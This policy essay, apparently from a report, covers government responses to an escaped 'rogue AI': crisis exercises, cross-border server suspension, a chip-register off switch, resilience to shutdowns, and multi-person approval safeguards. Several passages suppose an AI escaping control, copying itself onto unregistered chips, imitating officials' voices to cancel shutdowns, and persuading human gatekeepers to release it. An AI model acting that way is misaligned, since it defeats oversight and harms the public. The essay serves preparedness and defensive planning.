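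Some officials have begun to practise responding to an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated crisis. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Such sessions get officials to think about decisions they have never had to make, but they can't show whether a real order would reach a data centre. To test that, an agency would have to ring an operator without warning and ask it to disconnect a test server.

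Companies may be reluctant to take part. They hold most of the information about how their models fail, and some of it would embarrass them or help their competitors. Chatham House suggests anonymous or combined reports as a stopgap. These would be adequate for studying trends but wouldn't help find a particular machine. Chatham House also suggests including energy and telecommunications companies, which would have to carry out many of the measures.

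A contact list would also be useful to a rogue AI. If the AI could imitate an official's voice, it could order a hospital's servers shut down or tell a cloud company that the emergency was over. The people on the list therefore need a way to confirm one another's identity, such as printed code words exchanged in person.

### Procedures agreed across borders

No government can order a foreign data centre to switch off, and there may be no time to negotiate. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that a binding global agreement is currently possible. The United States sees little reason to restrict its AI industry by treaty, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis might change this, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear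 safety, so they want governments to have texts and institutions ready for the short period when agreement becomes possible.

The paper's case studies suggest that a crisis mostly strengthens institutions that already exist. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries could act quickly because they already had the staff and legal powers, and governments made the G20 their main forum for economic coordination. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything, and countries mostly acted separately. They also argued about where the virus came from, and would probably argue about who was responsible for a rogue AI if nobody knew who had launched it.

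From this, Chatham House draws several proposals:

- Governments would draft agreements in advance, made of separate parts that they could combine to suit the crisis.
- AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies, and allied institutes would form joint rapid-response teams.
- The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and a UN technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents.
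- National emergency powers would start automatically under conditions set beforehand, subject to limits from the courts.
- Leaders would have private channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The model for the draft agreements is a US-led plan to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The text was ready years before governments adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and the amendment took effect only in 2019. A treaty that slow might prevent a second rogue AI, but it wouldn't help much against the first. Much of the Chatham House paper is about how to govern AI after a crisis, so the hotline and the response teams are its most relevant ideas for the first week.

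A much smaller agreement might help more in that week. Two governments could agree that if one sends technical evidence in a set format, the other will suspend the suspected machines for up to 72 hours while its own experts check. The requesting country would pay for the lost computing time. Suspending the 900 servers in the uncooperative country described earlier, with eight chips each, for the full 72 hours would use up about 518,000 chip-hours. At roughly $3 per chip-hour, this would cost around $1.6 million, compared with about $270 million to buy the servers. The 72-hour limit would also reduce the harm if a government used a false alarm to disrupt a competitor.

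It would be easiest to start with allies, and Chatham House recommends this for the response teams because allies already share intelligence. But an AI could survive in countries outside the alliance. There is some interest in the problem in China. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the prominent Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang and the policy scholar Xue Lan signed a 2024 statement asking governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. A narrow procedure for suspending hacked servers would require far less of Beijing or Washington than a treaty with inspections.

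Poorer countries may have nobody who can examine a suspicious server. Chatham House proposes regional centres with shared investigators and equipment. Rich countries would benefit too, since any country that can't remove its copies of the AI could reinfect the rest.

### An off switch for AI development

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes a more ambitious proposal for an "Off Switch", meaning all the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to jointly stop dangerous AI activity. Governments would have to know where the advanced chips are, be able to check what those chips are doing, and have the legal power to stop them. A "Halt" would be the decision to use the switch, and it might last for decades.

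MIRI argues that people who oppose a halt should still want the ability to order one, just as a factory should have a fire alarm even if nobody expects a fire. The argument is fairly persuasive for the parts that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a register of chips. It is weaker for the full system, because inspectors in every large data centre would be expensive and intrusive even if no halt were ever ordered.

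The off switch would address two of the largest gaps: governments do not know where suitable machines are, and they have no authority over machines abroad. It would work best before an escape or very soon after. If the world had 20 million AI chips and the register covered 95% of them, the remaining million could run 125,000 copies of an AI that needs eight chips per copy. The register would also miss home computers, so it would do little against models small enough to run on them.

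Many of the roughly 400 research questions in MIRI's agenda concern how the off switch would work, including which computers governments would have to monitor after a halt, how they could monitor them, and what an emergency plan should contain. Officials can't order equipment for a system whose basic design is still a research question, so building the off switch is years away.

The agenda also compares the risks of its proposal with those of other approaches. It rates the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low with an off switch and halt. With light regulation, it rates the first two as high and war as medium. These ratings come from an organisation that already prefers a halt, but it acknowledges that its plan is difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy. It also sees a medium risk of "lock-in", in which a harmful political order becomes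 permanent. A government that controlled a body able to stop computing anywhere in the world could use it to cripple its rivals.

### Making a shutdown survivable

A shutdown is hard to order mainly because people need the things it would switch off. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends making society more resilient to the response, so that leaders will be willing to act when they should. In the earlier illustration, a $4 trillion blackout was worthwhile against a $16 trillion threat only if the threat was at least 50% likely to be real. If preparation halved the cost of the blackout, 25% would be enough. Against a $5 trillion threat, the $4 trillion blackout would never be worthwhile, but at half the cost it would be if the threat was at least 80% likely to be real.

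Paying to halve that cost would be worthwhile even if a blackout were unlikely. If a government has a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing one each year, the expected saving is $2 billion a year. The same preparations would help after storms and ordinary cyberattacks, which are far more common.

Manual controls are probably the most useful of these preparations. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. A water or power company can do this only if its equipment still has manual controls and enough employees know how to use them. Both become rarer as companies automate. Regulators could require each company to operate manually for one day a year, though companies would complain about the cost of keeping extra staff.

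Responders also need communications that don't depend on the internet or the mobile network. Satellite phones and shortwave radio would be enough for a few thousand people, such as grid controllers, hospital managers and network engineers. They can carry only a small fraction of normal traffic, and anyone can listen to an ordinary radio message. Keeping their batteries ready for an emergency depends more on routine testing than on money.

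Gruetzemacher says food may be the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He says no state has acted on that research, but some countries keep reserves for other reasons. Switzerland makes companies hold several months' supply of basic foods and also requires stocks of important medicines. Stocks wouldn't be enough in an internet shutdown, because warehouses use software to decide where goods go and shops use it to take payments. Suppliers would also need paper procedures and a way to give people credit.

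Gruetzemacher also wants backup for power and medical supplies, and warns that cutting off natural gas could be especially dangerous in cold countries in winter. Restarting a grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power shortly after noon. Operators restored almost all of it by the next morning, helped by connections to France and Morocco and by hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power. If a rogue AI forced several countries to shut down their grids at the same time, there might be no neighbour able to supply power. Operators would also have to reconnect hospitals while leaving data centres off, which is easier if the two are on separate lines.

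Governments tend to neglect all of these measures, cheap or expensive, after a few years without a serious incident. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to keep funding them. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, so a country's real gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the damage. Suppose one country earns $1 trillion a year from AI but loses 40% of it to accidents, while another starts two years later, earns $800 billion a year and loses 15%. The second country keeps $680 billion a year against the first country's $600 billion, and its total gain catches up 17 years after the first country started. That is too slow to interest most politicians, but a company could see the benefit the first time its AI agent deleted something important.

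Frelinger and Mueller likewise favour resilience because it doesn't require anyone to slow down AI development, which makes it easier to agree on than an off switch. Hand-operated pumps and stored food also have an advantage over the spare data centres mentioned earlier, because a rogue AI can't use them.

Gruetzemacher hopes that resilience would also deter an AI from trying to take control, because the attempt would be less likely to succeed. This might deter an AI that plans far ahead and weighs the risk of failure, but probably not a swarm of simple agents.

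### Defences based on physical limits

The preparations described so far might not stop an AI far more intelligent than people. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue that defence may still be possible because even a superintelligent system is limited by physics and mathematics. They borrow from security engineering, where engineers start with building blocks that rest on physical or mathematical facts, combine them into procedures people can follow, and state exactly what they assume an attacker can do.

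In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a secret message, and an AI called AIvan wants to read it. AIvan first finds keys stored on a computer, so the defenders move the keys offline. As AIvan is assumed to have greater abilities, up to inventing new physics, the defenders add shielding against radio signals and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Their last defence is a one-time pad.

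A one-time pad is a list of random letters as long as the message, which Alice and Bob share beforehand and use only once. Alice counts A as 0, B as 1 and so on, adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, and starts again at A after Z. If the message is STOP and the pad is JQXC, she sends BJLR. Bob subtracts the pad and gets STOP. Subtracting the pad FJDY from BJLR would give WAIT instead, and some pad would give each other four-letter word. Because every pad is equally likely, AIvan can learn nothing from the intercepted letters about which word Alice sent, however fast it can calculate.

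This guarantee is real but narrow. AIvan could still read the message on Bob's screen or steal the pad. If it guessed that the message was STOP and could alter it in transit, it could change it to WAIT, unless Alice and Bob had a separate check for tampering.

The AI could also persuade Bob to reveal the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the AI, so important actions should need approval from several people. Some informal evidence suggests that persuasion doesn't always work. In the 2000s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and he won some games and lost others.

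If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each person, and three people must agree independently, it has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading all three. But it might be able to try at many sites, and across 1,000 sites with the same rule, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Requiring five people per site would lower this to about 1%. However, the people may not decide independently, because colleagues tend to trust each other and the AI could show them all the same false evidence.

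Requiring more people also slows action. If five people are needed and each is available 95% of the time, all five are available only 77% of the time. It therefore makes sense to let one or two people stop a dangerous system but require several to restart it. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar arrangement for power stations, in which people could shut them down with a physical control that no cyberattack can bypass, but two people would have to authorise a restart in person. He also suggests robots that stop working unless a human-controlled system regularly renews their permission.

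Critics of the argument say that many of the proposed safeguards have already failed against people. Stuxnet reached Iranian equipment that had no internet connection. Radio shielding doesn't help if somebody carries a device through the door. The critics also point out how much needs protecting, including weapons, chemical plants, water supplies and millions of cars. Replacing or rebuilding it all would take many years, and an AI might improve much faster than that. It might also find a form of attack that nobody had thought to defend against.

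Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their argument as a hypothesis. They hope mainly that these defences would force an attacker to spend more time and effort, giving people a better chance of noticing it, and they don't claim that the defences would make anyone invulnerable. They are probably right, and the best use of the idea is to protect a few critical things very well, such as nuclear command systems and the controls of the grid. The critics are more convincing about defending the whole economy. Gruetzemacher warns that governments shouldn't design defences only for human attackers, who get tired and can try only a few things at once.

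### Abuse, false confidence and prevention

Governments can misuse any shutdown mechanism, and attackers can take it over. Some governments already shut down the internet to silence their own people. In two runs of RAND's exercise, players worried about civil rights and security if every connected product had a shutdown switch. Chatham House proposes combining emergency powers with transparency and limits from the courts. These safeguards work in countries with independent courts, but governments elsewhere can probably already shut down what they like.

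The risk of hijacking depends partly on how the switches are designed. Suppose each of 1,000 sites has its own switch, and an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing each switch in a given year. About ten sites fail every year, which a country can cope with. If one central switch controls all the sites and has the same 1% chance of being captured, all 1,000 fail together about once a century. Local switches with no network connection are therefore safer, though people have to be on site to use them.

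Preparation can also make people overconfident. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, but both then had far more Covid-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked below them. Before WannaCry, Britain's health department had a plan for cyberattacks but hadn't tested it locally. A developer might take more risks if there were a written plan for a rogue AI, believing that somebody could always shut the system down. Officials who believe that a blackout is survivable may order one too readily.

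Unannounced drills are the best remedy for a government's overconfidence in its own plan, because they usually go badly at first. Publishing at least some of the failures makes that overconfidence harder to sustain. These preparations do not remove the danger of a needless shutdown, but they reduce the harm it would do.

The most serious objection is that the money would do more good if spent on prevention. Vermeer largely agrees. He suggests combining several measures, such as AI tools, then an internet shutdown and a nuclear pulse only as a last resort, but thinks even this might not be enough. He concludes that without effective ways to end such a crisis, preventing one is imperative. Prevention also covers cases in which people could never regain control.

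Response should still get some funding. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a rogue AI that would cause a $10 trillion loss, so the expected loss is $100 billion a year. Reducing the probability by a tenth saves $10 billion a year, and so does averting a tenth of the loss. Doing both saves $19 billion. The next dollar should go wherever it reduces the expected loss most. Because governments have done so little about response, some very cheap steps are still available, such as a staffed telephone line. More ambitious defences would need large sums, which are harder to justify ahead of better security at AI companies.

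No one knows how well preventive laws would work, either. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts because the effect of such measures was so uncertain. Some work also serves both prevention and response. Protecting weights makes an escape less likely, and monitoring agents helps to prevent and detect one.

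### A checklist for officials

An official could use the following questions to judge a country's readiness. A "yes" should count only if somebody has tested it within the past year.

1. Can the duty officer reach someone with the authority to switch off machines at every major developer, cloud company and data-centre operator within 30 minutes, at night and without email?
2. Would a report of an AI doing something nobody asked for reach the right team the same day?
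3. Is it clear who can order a shutdown, and does the order bind data-centre operators as well as developers?
4. Do agencies and cloud companies keep enough records to investigate a break-in three months later?
5. Is there a list of the systems to disconnect first, and can their staff run them by hand?
6. Has the government practised a request to suspend servers with other countries, including at least one rival?
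7. How many days could hospitals, water companies and food suppliers manage without the internet, and how many without the grid?
8. Can engineers restore power to hospitals while keeping data centres off?
9. Do the emergency powers expire automatically, and can a court review their use?
10. Has anyone decided what evidence would justify reconnecting?
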